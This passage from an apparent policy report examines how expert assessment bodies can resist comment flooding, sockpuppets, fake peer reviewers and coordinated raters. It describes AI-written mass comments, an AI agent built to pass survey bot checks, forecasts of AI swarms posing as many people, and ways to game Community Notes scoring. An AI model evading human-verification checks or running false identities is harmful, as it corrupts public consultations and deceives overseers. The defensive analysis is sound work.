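Many of the fake comments of 2017 were easy to spot once someone looked. The data scientist Jeff Kao found 1.3 million that software had generated from one template by swapping in synonyms. A language model doesn't need a template. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early, weak model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments the federal government received, and people Weiss asked to tell them from human comments did no better than guessing. He then told the government what he had done and asked it to disregard the comments.

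Businesses now sell such help. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have discouraged new gas-fired furnaces and water heaters. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that the agency had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three replied that they knew nothing about the messages. That is too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 were fake. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, though board members may have had other reasons to vote no.

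In Britain, a service called Objector offers to scan a planning application, look for legal grounds to object and draft the letter for £45, *The Guardian* reported in 2025. A resident who uses it is a real person with a real complaint, and the letter may be better than one they could have written alone. An assessment body shouldn't reject a comment on a draft because a machine wrote it, especially if the sender's first language is not English. But it should expect many more long, polite comments full of references, and it will have to check those references.

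### Better access for the companies

Companies can bypass open review if the drafters meet them separately. The EU faced complaints that this happened with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can comply with parts of the AI Act. Nearly 1,000 participants registered to help draft the code. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Bengio, wrote three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version followed in July.

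Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in *Coded for privileged access* (2025) that the companies that build the models had far better access than everyone else. The companies attended special workshops with the chairs. Civil society groups, publishers and smaller firms mostly took part in large online meetings, where they could type questions and vote for other people's with emoji.

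The Commission repeated what it had said in its 2024 call for participants, that the chairs needed to hear from the companies directly because they were the code's main addressees. The other participants would receive minutes of the workshops. The chairs did need to know whether a company could carry out what they were asking. But the other participants would read the minutes after the discussion, too late to challenge a claim that a safety test would cost too much. The third draft also moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that companies had to assess to an optional list. The change suited the companies, but that does not prove that the workshops caused it.

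Flooding and private access can reinforce each other. Experts facing 50,000 comments will be tempted to call a few people they trust, many of whom work for large companies. Fear of manipulation can also narrow a review from the start. Hughes's *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* cites research that found non-governmental organisations play only a shallow part in the IPCC, partly because of worries about the influence of climate sceptics. An AI panel will need to speak to developers, but it could publish a note of each meeting within a few days and invite written replies before it finalises the relevant passage.

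### Why arguments count and votes do not

People choose whether to comment on a draft, so even if every commenter is genuine, the number who take each side does not measure what the public or the experts think. If a draft claims that some AI agents hide their actions from their users, 10,000 people disagreeing does not make the claim false, but one person can undermine it by showing that the authors misread the main study.

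The number of comments matters when they report separate observations. If 300 nurses each describe a mistranslation in their own clinic, the panel learns something it could not learn from one nurse. But it would be using their comments as evidence, so it would need to know when and where each mistake happened, and whether 300 nurses had really seen one.

Even if the experts give no weight to the number of comments, somebody has to read them. At six minutes each, 50,000 comments take 5,000 hours. That is nearly three years of full-time work for one person, or 125 hours for each of the UN panel's 40 members, who are unpaid and have other jobs. Six minutes is barely enough time to find the passage a comment refers to and write a short reply, let alone read a study it cites. If an AI model can write a comment for one cent and an expert's time is worth $50 an hour, someone who wants to delay the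 report can spend $500 on comments that take up $250,000 worth of the panel's time.

### Limiting the cost of a flood

The panel can save most of this time by grouping comments that make the same point and answering each point once. Suppose each answer takes 30 minutes, and staff check the software's grouping by reading a random 2% of the 50,000 comments, at six minutes each.

| What the 50,000 comments contain | Hours for answers | Hours for the check | Total |
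|---|---|---|---|
| 200 distinct points, mostly from form letters | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1,000 distinct points | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| 10,000 distinct points, many invented by AI | 5,000 | 100 | 5,100 |

Grouping similar comments works very well against form letters but hardly at all against an attacker who uses AI to invent thousands of different objections. It can also hide a good comment. If 5,000 letters complain that a chapter exaggerates a risk, and one of them also points out an arithmetic error in the chapter's main table, software may put all 5,000 together. Staff should use the software to look for new facts and references within each group, and should let commenters see which group their comment is in and challenge that placement.

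Grouping should not penalise people for working together. Between 2018 and 2021, associations of young polar scientists organised six group reviews of IPCC reports, with more than 600 participants from over 70 countries. Their comments may have looked coordinated because the participants were openly working together.

A limit on comments per person would have stopped Gray from sending 1,898, but it would also stop a careful reader from reporting 80 errors in a long chapter. Under a milder rule, the authors would answer each person's 30 most important comments individually and could answer the rest in groups. Reviewers would then have to decide which of their points mattered most, which would also help the authors. But an attacker can get around any limit by inventing more people, so a limit is only as effective as the checks on whether commenters are real.

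Publishing reviewers' names discourages some abuse, since few professors want a foolish comment attached to their name for years. But Edwards observed that authors may give more weight to comments from senior scientists, and often cannot tell whether they are responding to expertise or to prestige. Publishing names also deters employees from commenting when they know that their company has hidden a bad test result. The panel could hide reviewers' names from the authors until they have drafted their answers, then publish the names at the end. A few trusted staff could accept confidential comments from people who would be at risk if named.

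A newer idea is to ask for proof that a human understands the submission. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted this as an experiment for 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limits each author to five submissions, makes them public under the authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

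In November 2026 the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences. The total doubled despite the rules, although it might have risen even more without them. A limit of five does little when many more people submit one or two papers each. The videos may still help reviewers reject weak papers more quickly.

Assessment bodies need such proof less than a conference does. STOC has to know whether authors understand their own results because it gives them credit that can help them get a job. If a student uses AI to find a false number in a draft report, the number is false whether or not the student could explain why. Even a misleading comment may come from a paid lobbyist who understands it perfectly. Compulsory videos would also deter people who are shy, disabled or unsure of their English. The panel could require proof only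 from people who want to submit far more than the usual number of comments, and replace the video with a ten-minute call.

Edwards warns that asking IPCC reviewers for stronger evidence of expertise could lead to a backlash over transparency. A similar requirement for AI reviewers would also exclude people such as nurses and teachers, who see what AI systems do in their workplaces but may have no publications.

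### What the UN panel could manage

The UN Scientific Panel on AI wrote its first report before consulting widely. In the report, it promised to hold "structured consultations" with scientists, but it did not explain who may take part or whether anyone will answer their comments.

The panel cannot copy the IPCC's timetable. The latest IPCC expert review, for the seventh assessment's physical science report, ran from 10 August to 2 October 2026, according to AGNES, a group that supports African climate negotiators. Two rounds of that length, with months of processing in between, would take most of the panel's year. But the panel could manage one round of four weeks, with a published answer to every distinct point. It would have to release a draft by early February 2027, about three months before it presents its report to governments, to leave a month for the answers and another for editing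 and translation.

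## Telling one participant from many

Someone who comments on a draft under thirty names can get around any per-person limit, and if the comments all agree, the experts may mistake one opinion for thirty. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. The attacker gains influence by creating many identities that the system counts as separate participants.

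### Douceur's proof

John Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a system without a trusted authority to vouch for identities cannot in general stop one participant from posing as many. He was writing about networks of computers that share work, but his reasoning also applies to people. Without such an authority, a body can test newcomers itself or rely on the word of members it has already accepted.

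A test makes each newcomer do something that takes effort. Suppose a body asks everyone who wants to comment to complete a two-hour online course. It can't ask for much more, because a nurse with a full-time job has to be able to pass. A lobbying firm with 1,000 spare staff hours can pass 500 times by having its employees retake the course under new names. If the course stays open all year, they can keep doing this without limit.

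Vouching fails in a different way. If a body admits anyone recommended by three members, three dishonest members can bring in as many false ones as they like. Even an attacker without accomplices can succeed if members don't tell each other whom they have recommended. In a body with 300 honest members, the attacker can gain 100 false identities by approaching 100 separate groups of three, using a different name each time.

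Douceur found that a system could avoid these problems only if all participants had nearly equal resources, everyone checked every identity at the same time, and each identity needed more participants to vouch for it than there were dishonest participants. He considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system. They are even less realistic for a body open to both Microsoft and retired schoolteachers, whose resources are far from equal.

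The proof does not show where to find a trusted authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offered no way to ensure that the authority gives each person only one identity, and that in practice somebody must check by hand or in person. But the proof only rules out a guarantee against false identities. A body can still make them harder to create, or use voting rules that tolerate a limited number of them.

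### The volunteer who took over xz Utils

An attacker may need only a few false identities if they pressure the right person. Many versions of the Linux operating system include xz Utils, a free program for compressing files. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as what he called an "unpaid hobby project".

According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless improvement in October 2021, and more followed. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began to complain that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four contributions. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained a related program. Collin apologised and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

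The complaints got harsher. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote in June. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens said he was sorry to hear it but that "the community desires more", and suggested Collin hand over part of the work. By the end of June, Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer, and by the end of the year Jia Tan could change the program directly.

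Jia Tan then did more than a year of ordinary maintenance. In February 2024, 28 months after the first contribution, Jia Tan hid a backdoor in the program. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on other people's computers without logging in. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, received messages under more unknown names urging it to adopt the new release.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test system were using an unusual amount of computing power. He investigated and published a warning on 29 March, about five weeks after the release (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). OSnews wrote that he had found the backdoor "more or less by accident". By the time of his warning, the backdoor had reached only test versions of the major Linux systems.

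Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Kumar and Ens were probably sockpuppets, false identities run by someone who is hiding their real identity or already taking part under another name. Cox considers this likely because many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data.

A few weeks later, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) reported a similar attempt on a JavaScript project. The project's foundation had received a series of nearly identical emails under different names. The emails demanded an urgent security update without citing a specific problem, and asked the foundation to put their author in charge. The foundation had security rules and did not depend on a single tired volunteer, and it gave nobody access.

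An assessment body's equivalent of Jia Tan might be a volunteer who checks references for two years, answers every email within the hour and is then allowed to edit the draft, just as strangers start complaining that the report is late. A panel of 40 unpaid experts would be glad of the help. The panel will lose its best volunteers if it treats helpful people as suspects, but it can take its time granting editing rights, ignore endorsements from people nobody has met, and have a second person check every change, including those by trusted colleagues.

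Part of the backdoor was only in the packaged release, so people who read the project's public working files would not have seen that part. An assessment body should also compare the report it publishes with the text its experts approved, which software can do in seconds.

### Fake peer reviewers

Scientific journals have had this problem for more than a decade. Many let authors suggest reviewers and supply the reviewers' email addresses. An author can name a real scientist, give an address the author controls, and write the review.

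In July 2014 the publisher SAGE retracted 60 articles from the *Journal of Vibration and Control*. It had spent 14 months investigating a researcher in Taiwan whom it suspected of inventing reviewers for his own papers and those of his friends. The ring may have used up to 130 email accounts, according to Physics Today's *Peer-review fraud cited in retraction of 60 academic papers* (2014). By August 2015 journals had retracted 250 papers for fake reviews (infoDOCKET, 2015, *Fake peer review*).

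Paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers, then greatly expanded this trade. In September 2022 the publisher Hindawi and its owner, Wiley, announced the retraction of 511 papers because of suspicious reviewer activity alone, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022). By early 2024 Hindawi had retracted more than 10,000. Some of these cases involved real reviewers and editors who had been compromised, rather than invented people. Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues* reports that one Elsevier journal has retracted 120 papers since June 2026 for coordinated manipulation of peer review.

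*Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes 94 false reviewer profiles on OpenReview, the platform that most leading AI conferences use. Dishonest researchers registered under other scientists' names and publication records, then tried to get assigned to review their own papers so they could recommend acceptance. Some ran several profiles to improve their chances.

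All 94 fake profiles had email addresses that were confirmed by clicking a link, and 92 of the addresses were from well-regarded universities. Many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses, so a visitor could make one that looked like a professor's. OpenReview's staff may not have found every fake profile, and conferences that reuse last year's reviewer list may keep inviting any that were missed.

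### What AI has changed

Besides writing comments, AI can now pose as a person answering a survey. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood describes an AI agent he built to do this. It solved logic puzzles, followed instructions, got past questions designed to expose machines, and passed 99.8% of the standard checks. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human.

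His experiment showed that an agent can do this, but not how often it happens. A later study, covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, looked at about 4,800 responses collected by 12 survey companies and found that fewer than 1% probably contained machine-written text. At a thirteenth company, about 16% of 400 responses did. That company supplied more suspicious responses (about 64) than the other twelve combined (fewer than 48), so the rate seems to depend a lot on how carefully a company recruits.

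Prolific, the survey company that paid for that study and built its detection tool, has an interest in showing that online surveys still work. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also argue that Westwood overstates the case and mixes up different risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. *PNAS*, the journal that published Westwood's article, rejected their reply.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues go further in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), warning of groups of AI agents that work together and imitate how people behave in a community. This is a forecast, and they write that the eventual impact is "not predetermined". Neither they nor Westwood showed AI agents maintaining several separate identities among experts for two years, as someone did in the xz case.

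An assessment body should plan for attacks like the one on xz, even though they have been rare. That attack took somebody years of patient, competent work, which is probably why there have been few like it. But an AI agent can do useful chores for a hundred organisations at once and wait to see which offer it more access.

### Ways of checking identity

STM's *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), a report from the scientific publishers' association, separates trust in who somebody is from trust in what they claim about themselves. A passport shows who a participant is but not whether they know anything about AI. A list of papers shows expertise only if the account holder wrote them.

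The newest kind of check confirms that a participant is a real person and reveals nothing else about them. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that people can use to pass such a check on a website. The issuer gives each person at most one, after checking something offline, such as a document or the person's presence. The holder has a different pseudonym on each website. Cryptography prevents anyone from using one credential to open two accounts on the same site. It also prevents the websites and the issuer from tracing the pseudonyms to the holder, even if they pool their records.

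| Check | What the participant proves | What the body learns | What a false identity costs | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional email | Control of an inbox at a university or other employer | Usually a name and an employer | Almost nothing for someone who can create extra addresses there | Independent researchers and people whose employer gives them no address |
| Researcher ID | Control of an account, plus any papers or jobs that an organisation has confirmed | A name and a career record | Nothing for an empty account, but years of work or a dishonest institution for a confirmed record | Beginners, and practitioners who don't publish |
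| Vouching | That existing members will support them | Who knows whom | One or more dishonest or careless members | Newcomers without contacts |
| Government ID | That an official document belongs to them | A legal name and usually a nationality | A good forgery or a willing lender, but very little for a state | People without papers, or afraid of their government |
| Personhood credential | That an issuer has accepted them as a person | A pseudonym, and that a person holds it | A real person's help or a dishonest issuer | People who cannot reach an issuer or do not trust one |

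The most common researcher ID comes from ORCID, a registry that gives researchers a permanent number. Shah and colleagues note that ORCID does not verify anyone's identity or prevent people from registering twice. The number becomes useful when a university or publisher confirms an entry in the record, because an assessment body then knows whom to ask if the entry proves false.

Vouching needs limits. Suppose each member may vouch for two newcomers, who may each vouch for two more. After ten rounds, one dishonest member could bring in 2,046 fake members (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024). If only members whom the staff have met may vouch, the same person could bring in only two. Shah and colleagues also want consequences for people who vouch for a fraud, though harsh penalties would make members reluctant to help a stranger from a country with few researchers.

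The best-known attempt to prove personhood on a large scale is World ID, which scans people's irises with a metal sphere called the Orb. About 17.9 million people had verified themselves by April 2026, and Zoom, DocuSign and Tinder were testing or introducing it (Axios, 2026, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*). Only about 0.2% of the world's population had therefore been verified, so a body that required a World ID would exclude almost everyone. Data protection authorities in Brazil, Kenya, Spain and elsewhere have investigated the project, and it has faced fines and orders to delete data (IAPP, 2025, *Sam Altman, Alex Blania discuss Tools for Humanity's biometric technology*).

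Sam Altman runs OpenAI and chairs the company behind World ID. *Personhood credentials* does not recommend any particular system, although two of its lead authors worked at OpenAI. It favors giving people a choice of issuers, none of which need to use biometrics. But the limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately, so if a body accepts credentials from five issuers, one person may be able to open five accounts.

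Most journals still do very little to verify researchers' identities. In *Moving from identifier to identity for researchers*, Lloyd (2026) writes that most editorial systems accept a personal email address as proof of identity. He argues that even small extra costs would put many fraudsters out of business, since most fraud comes from paper mills that depend on cheap automation. He also wants several routes to verification, so that publishers avoid "replacing an integrity problem with an exclusion problem".

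Small costs deter a paper mill because it has to make a profit, but they would hardly deter a government or a large company. If a convincing false identity cost $200, the $4.2 million that broadband companies spent on their comment campaign in 2017 would buy 21,000 of them.

An assessment body needs stricter checks as people gain more power. Someone reporting an error in a draft can use any confirmed email address, because the experts can check the error itself. Someone who wants more than the usual number of individual answers could show a personhood credential or an institutional login. Anyone who will edit the text should give the staff their real name, show a confirmed record of work and talk to two specialists in the field.

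### Researchers who need a pseudonym

Suppose a scientist at a state university has evidence that her government uses AI to track a minority. Her work email, ORCID record or passport would expose her if the wrong person saw it. She may not know any member well enough to ask for support, and asking could be dangerous. A personhood credential could protect her, but her government may be the only issuer she can reach, and she would then have to trust it to have built a system that cannot trace her.

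She would also have to trust the assessment body not to leak her name, unless it never had her name. *When AI reviews science* (2026) describes a leak at OpenReview in which data that the system should have removed could reveal people's identities despite rules on anonymity.

What she writes may identify her too. *ECHO* (2026) tests whether published reviews can be linked to the reviewers' own papers, using reviews from a platform where reviewers' names are public. The researchers removed names, employers and other obvious clues before testing. They treat their results as evidence of a privacy risk and advise journals to consider what several published documents might reveal together.

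The safest arrangement might be for a trusted organisation abroad, such as a foreign university or a human rights group, to check who she is and what she knows. It would tell the body her expertise and any conflicts of interest, but not her name. The body would publish only a paraphrase of her comment, and delay it if the date could identify her. Only a few staff would know which organisation had vouched for her.

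An attacker can also exploit pseudonymity by inventing a persecuted scientist. Pseudonymous contributors should therefore be able to supply evidence and point out errors, but not draft findings or vote on them. The experts would use this evidence only as far as they could confirm it independently. The report will sometimes lose true information this way, but otherwise the experts would be asking readers to believe a claim when nobody can check it or question its source.

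### Real documents for false experts

A government can also make a false expert look real. It can issue a genuine passport in an invented name, have a state university create an email address and confirm a job on ORCID, and publish a few papers in a journal it controls. STM warns of the same danger on a smaller scale, from a dishonest administrator who creates accounts at a university. Douceur's remedy of relying on a trusted authority fails here because that authority is the attacker.

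The UN would find it hard to declare that it trusts passports from some member states and not others. It can instead ask everyone for evidence that no single government controls, such as papers with co-authors in several countries or talks at foreign conferences over many years. Older records deserve more trust, although the xz case shows that someone can build a false one over two years. A conversation with specialists will expose an impostor who knows little about the subject, if the specialists can be sure that no person or machine is supplying the answers.

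Such a rule would also make it harder for some honest scientists to become authors, because their governments don't let them travel or publish abroad, though they could still send in evidence. If a false expert gets through anyway, a cap on members from any one country, like the UN panel's cap of two, limits the damage.

### Real people following instructions

Even a perfect check that every account belongs to one real person would not stop a company from asking 500 employees to register. Each would have a genuine passport, email address and career. STM concedes there is no straightforward defence against people who deliberately let others use their accounts. Shah and colleagues mention rings of real researchers who agree to recommend each other's papers.

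People will do this for quite small sums. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how a researcher named Litman traced apparent bots in online surveys to people abroad who were answering for money. He also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold survey workers' account numbers. A market like that could just as easily supply commenters on a draft report.

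An assessment body can ask all commenters to state who employs them, whether anyone paid or instructed them to comment, and whether someone else wrote the text. Those who answer yes should keep their right to a reply, since otherwise they would have a reason to lie. If a commenter does lie, the staff will have clear grounds to remove the account.

Paid participants do more harm when they claim first-hand experience. If 300 nurses report mistranslations, staff could phone ten of them at random. If 100 of the 300 are reading from a script, the chance of reaching at least one of those 100 is about 98% (1 − (2/3)^10). The caller still has to recognize the script, so it helps to ask for details it is unlikely to include, such as what the nurse did next.

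## Combining many judgements

Identity checks will never catch every false participant, and some genuine participants will be following someone else's instructions. How much harm these participants can do depends on how the body combines everyone's answers into one result. Under some rules, a single dishonest answer can move the result as far as its author likes, while other rules limit how far the result can move until almost half of the answers are dishonest.

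### Means, medians and trimmed means

Suppose 100 experts estimate the chance that AI agents will cause a major accident within five years. Eighty-five answer honestly, and their answers average 10%. The other 15 have secretly agreed to answer 90%. The mean is then (85 × 10% + 15 × 90%) / 100 = 22%. The colluders have more than doubled the estimate, and a reader who sees only the final figure can't know that.

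The median is the middle answer in order of size. With 100 answers it lies halfway between the 50th and the 51st. The colluders fill places 86 to 100, so both middle answers are honest. If the honest answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points, the colluders raise the median from 10% to only about 11%.

To calculate a trimmed mean, staff drop a fixed share of the answers at the top and bottom of the range and average the rest. This uses more of the honest answers than the median does, but it works badly once the colluders outnumber the answers dropped at their end.

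Statisticians compare such rules by their breakdown point, the share of false inputs at which an attacker can push the result to any value.

| Rule | Breakdown point | Result with 15 colluders |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | A single answer | 22% |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 10% at each end | Just over 10% | 16% |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 20% at each end | Just over 20% | 11% |
| Median | 50% | 11% |

When the answers are percentages, one liar among 100 people can move the mean by at most one percentage point, because nobody can answer more than 100%. But when the answers have no upper limit, as when the body asks what an accident would cost, one liar can raise the mean as much as they like.

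Colluders still have some influence below the breakdown point. If 40 of the 100 experts colluded, the median would rise to about 14%, near the top of the honest range. They have much more influence when honest experts disagree sharply. Suppose 45 honest experts answer 2% and 40 answer 30%. Their median is 2%, but 15 colluders can raise it to 30%. Answering 35% would have the same effect as answering 90% and would look more reasonable.

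No method of averaging can correct a mistake that most of the honest experts share. *Trust the crowd*, a study of crowdsourced fact-checking, cites the classic conditions for accurate group judgement, including independent opinions and diverse perspectives. If 60 of the 100 experts had relied on Monsanto's ghostwritten glyphosate review, the median would probably have matched Monsanto's view even without collusion. An assessment body can at least collect first estimates privately, before members hear their best-known colleague's view.

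### How many votes a proposal needs

Some questions need a yes or no answer, such as whether to change a sentence in last year's report. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) works out how large a majority a group needs when some of its voters are fake. The majority should be large enough that fake voters can't force through a change that most honest voters do not support, but small enough that honest voters can make a change even if every fake voter opposes it.

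Let *s* be the share of voters who are false, and suppose they all vote yes. Honest voters make up 1 − *s* of the total, so a majority of them is more than (1 − *s*)/2. A proposal therefore needs yes votes from more than *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = (1 + *s*)/2 of all voters before anyone can be sure that most honest voters support it.

If the false voters all vote no instead, every yes vote must come from an honest voter. The share of honest voters who must vote yes is then (1 + *s*)/2 divided by 1 − *s*.

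| Share of false voters | Share of all votes needed (more than) | Share of honest votes needed if every false voter opposes (more than) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| One third | Two thirds | 100%, which is impossible |

When exactly a third of the voters are false, even a unanimous honest vote reaches only two thirds and falls just short. From that point on, the false voters can block any change, although they still cannot force one through.

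This assumes that every honest voter takes part. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) allows for abstention and finds that both guarantees are possible only if three times the false share plus twice the abstaining share is less than 1. Suppose a body has 100 registered voters, of whom 10 are false and 30 are honest people who don't vote. A proposal then needs at least 56 of the 70 votes cast: 46 for a majority of the 90 honest people, in case all 30 abstainers oppose it, and 10 more in case all the false voters support it. If the false voters all oppose it instead, 56 of the 60 honest people who vote must say yes.

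Organisers can relax the rule if the people who don't vote hold much the same views as those who do, and 41 of the 70 votes would then normally be enough. But abstention is rarely random in an assessment body, because busy lecturers will miss more votes than lobbyists whose employers pay them to take part.

The body also needs an estimate of *s*. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters. If staff check 100 voters and find five false identities, the true share could still be around 10%, and the check will miss any false identities convincing enough to pass it. The body should therefore set its threshold well above what the sample suggests.

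A high threshold protects whatever is already in place. That suits the wording of an accepted report, which nobody should be able to rewrite with a few hundred fake accounts. It is a problem for new findings, because if one misses the threshold, nothing is published, and that may be what a company with a stake in the result wants.

For numbers, Shahaf and colleagues combine the threshold with the median. Suppose last year's report put a risk at 10%, and this year's median is higher. If up to a fifth of the voters may be false, staff drop the highest fifth of the answers and take the median of the rest. If that median is still above 10%, it becomes the new estimate. Otherwise the estimate stays at 10%. This limits false voters' influence, but the estimate may be slower to reflect a real change in the evidence.

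### Rewarding agreement between camps

A high threshold does not show whether support comes from one side or from several. Eighty supporters out of 100 may all belong to one well-organised camp. A bridging rule deals with this by giving higher scores to content approved by people who usually disagree.

The best-known example is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes under misleading posts, and others rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the formula behind it, which predicts each rating:

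*predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)*

The rater term is high for people who call almost everything helpful. Each rater and each note also has a viewpoint, a number that may be positive or negative, and the predicted rating is higher when the two have the same sign. The software finds the numbers that best fit everyone's past ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right. The note term is the support that generous raters and shared viewpoints don't explain. X publishes a note only if this term reaches 0.40 and the note passes several other checks.

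Suppose ten people rate two notes. Eight belong to camp A, with a viewpoint of +1, and two to camp B, with a viewpoint of −1. The overall mean is 0.2 and all the rater terms are zero.

| | Camp A (8 raters) | Camp B (2 raters) | Found it helpful | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 8 helpful | 2 not helpful | 80% | 0.30 |
| Note 2 | 6 helpful, 2 not helpful | 2 helpful | 80% | 0.675 |

For Note 1, the average rating is 1 in camp A and 0 in camp B. A note term of 0.3 and a note viewpoint of 0.5 fit these averages exactly, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. For Note 2, the averages are 0.75 and 1, so the note term is 0.675 and the viewpoint is −0.125. Both notes have 80% support, but only Note 2's note term passes the 0.40 threshold.

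X is more cautious than this example. Its formula penalises large note terms. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), this has the same effect as giving every new note about nine extra ratings of zero. With that penalty and a smaller one on viewpoints, Note 2 would score about 0.29 and would not appear yet. With 30 ratings in the same proportions, it would score about 0.46 and appear.

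The online consultation tool Polis uses a similar idea. Participants vote on one another's short statements, and the software groups them by how they voted. It then favours statements that the different groups agree on, as Wojcik and colleagues describe. A simple way to score a statement is to multiply the groups' rates of agreement. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 70% of another scores 0.63, while one supported by 100% and 30% scores 0.30. Adding a thousand supporters to the more supportive group makes almost no difference to the score. But the software may put a coordinated bloc that votes unlike anyone else into its own group, and the bloc can then give a statement a low score by rejecting it.

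### The record of Community Notes

Twitter at first recommended notes that at least 84% of raters had found helpful. Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter compared this rule with bridging in a survey of 7,387 users in December 2021. Compared with people who saw no note, those who saw a note chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, and those who saw one chosen by bridging were 41% less likely. A second survey the next spring, which included some lower-scoring notes, found a reduction of 26%. Bridging seems to have helped, though the company was testing its own product.

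*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) found that bridging leaves more notes unresolved than the earlier rule did, but that the notes it does label have broader support.

Published notes are mostly accurate. Reviewers including a virologist and an infectious-disease doctor checked 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines, as reported in CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. According to Laprevotte, they found 98% of the notes accurate. *Fact-check?* (2026) looked at posts that users had asked about and found that inaccurate posts received visible notes more often than accurate ones in every topic. Even so, the share of posts with a visible note ranged from only 1.9% in sports to 5.1% in technology. Notes also seem to limit the spread of posts, since *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion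 of false information online* estimates that a post gets 46% fewer reposts once a note is attached.

But most notes never appear, and those that do are often late. Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of them, on average 26 hours after the post. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found a median delay of just over 15 hours. The difference may partly come from a few very late notes, which raise a mean much more than a median. Fortune (2025) reports that a third group of researchers, who measured the wait differently, got an average of 14 days for 2025.

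Publication is not always final either. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed, and 30% of them later disappeared. Further ratings may have exposed some of these as bad notes, but people who had already read them had no way of knowing that.

The shortage of ratings is getting worse. X has let AI systems write notes since July 2025. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), the number of submitted notes grew by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had failed only on their score and found that a third would have passed if they had kept receiving similar ratings. Many stopped receiving ratings because raters lose interest in a post within days.

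An assessment body that reports once a year can tolerate a delay of 26 hours. It can also avoid the shortage of ratings by asking every member to rate every draft finding. At two minutes each, 300 findings would take a member ten hours. Simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggest that this would help a lot. When every simulated rater rated every note, X's formula left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it left roughly 40% unpublished, even though all the raters were honest. The simulated crowds also differed in other ways, so sparse ratings may not explain the whole gap.

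### Coordinated raters

Truong and colleagues then added dishonest raters who marked down every helpful note from one side. When these made up about a fifth of raters, almost none of that side's helpful notes appeared, and the share of all its notes that X's formula published fell from around 20% to 1%. The other side's notes were unaffected. In some polarised or partisan crowds, 5% of raters were enough. X tries to exclude raters whose ratings often differ from the final outcome. In a related simulation, this filter worked until about 12% of raters were dishonest. Beyond that, they influenced the outcomes so much that their own ratings looked accurate.

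An attacker may instead want to promote a weak note. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found that coordinated accounts can build rating histories that make them look like people who disagree with each other, and then all support the same note. Under the core formula alone, fewer than ten such ratings could lift up to 10.7% of below-median notes over the threshold. No note that scored low enough to count as unhelpful could be lifted this way.

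Four of the researchers work on Community Notes, and X added a defence before they published. X now calculates two scores for each note, one from all ratings and one from only the ratings it asked contributors for, and holds the note back if the scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into that sample.

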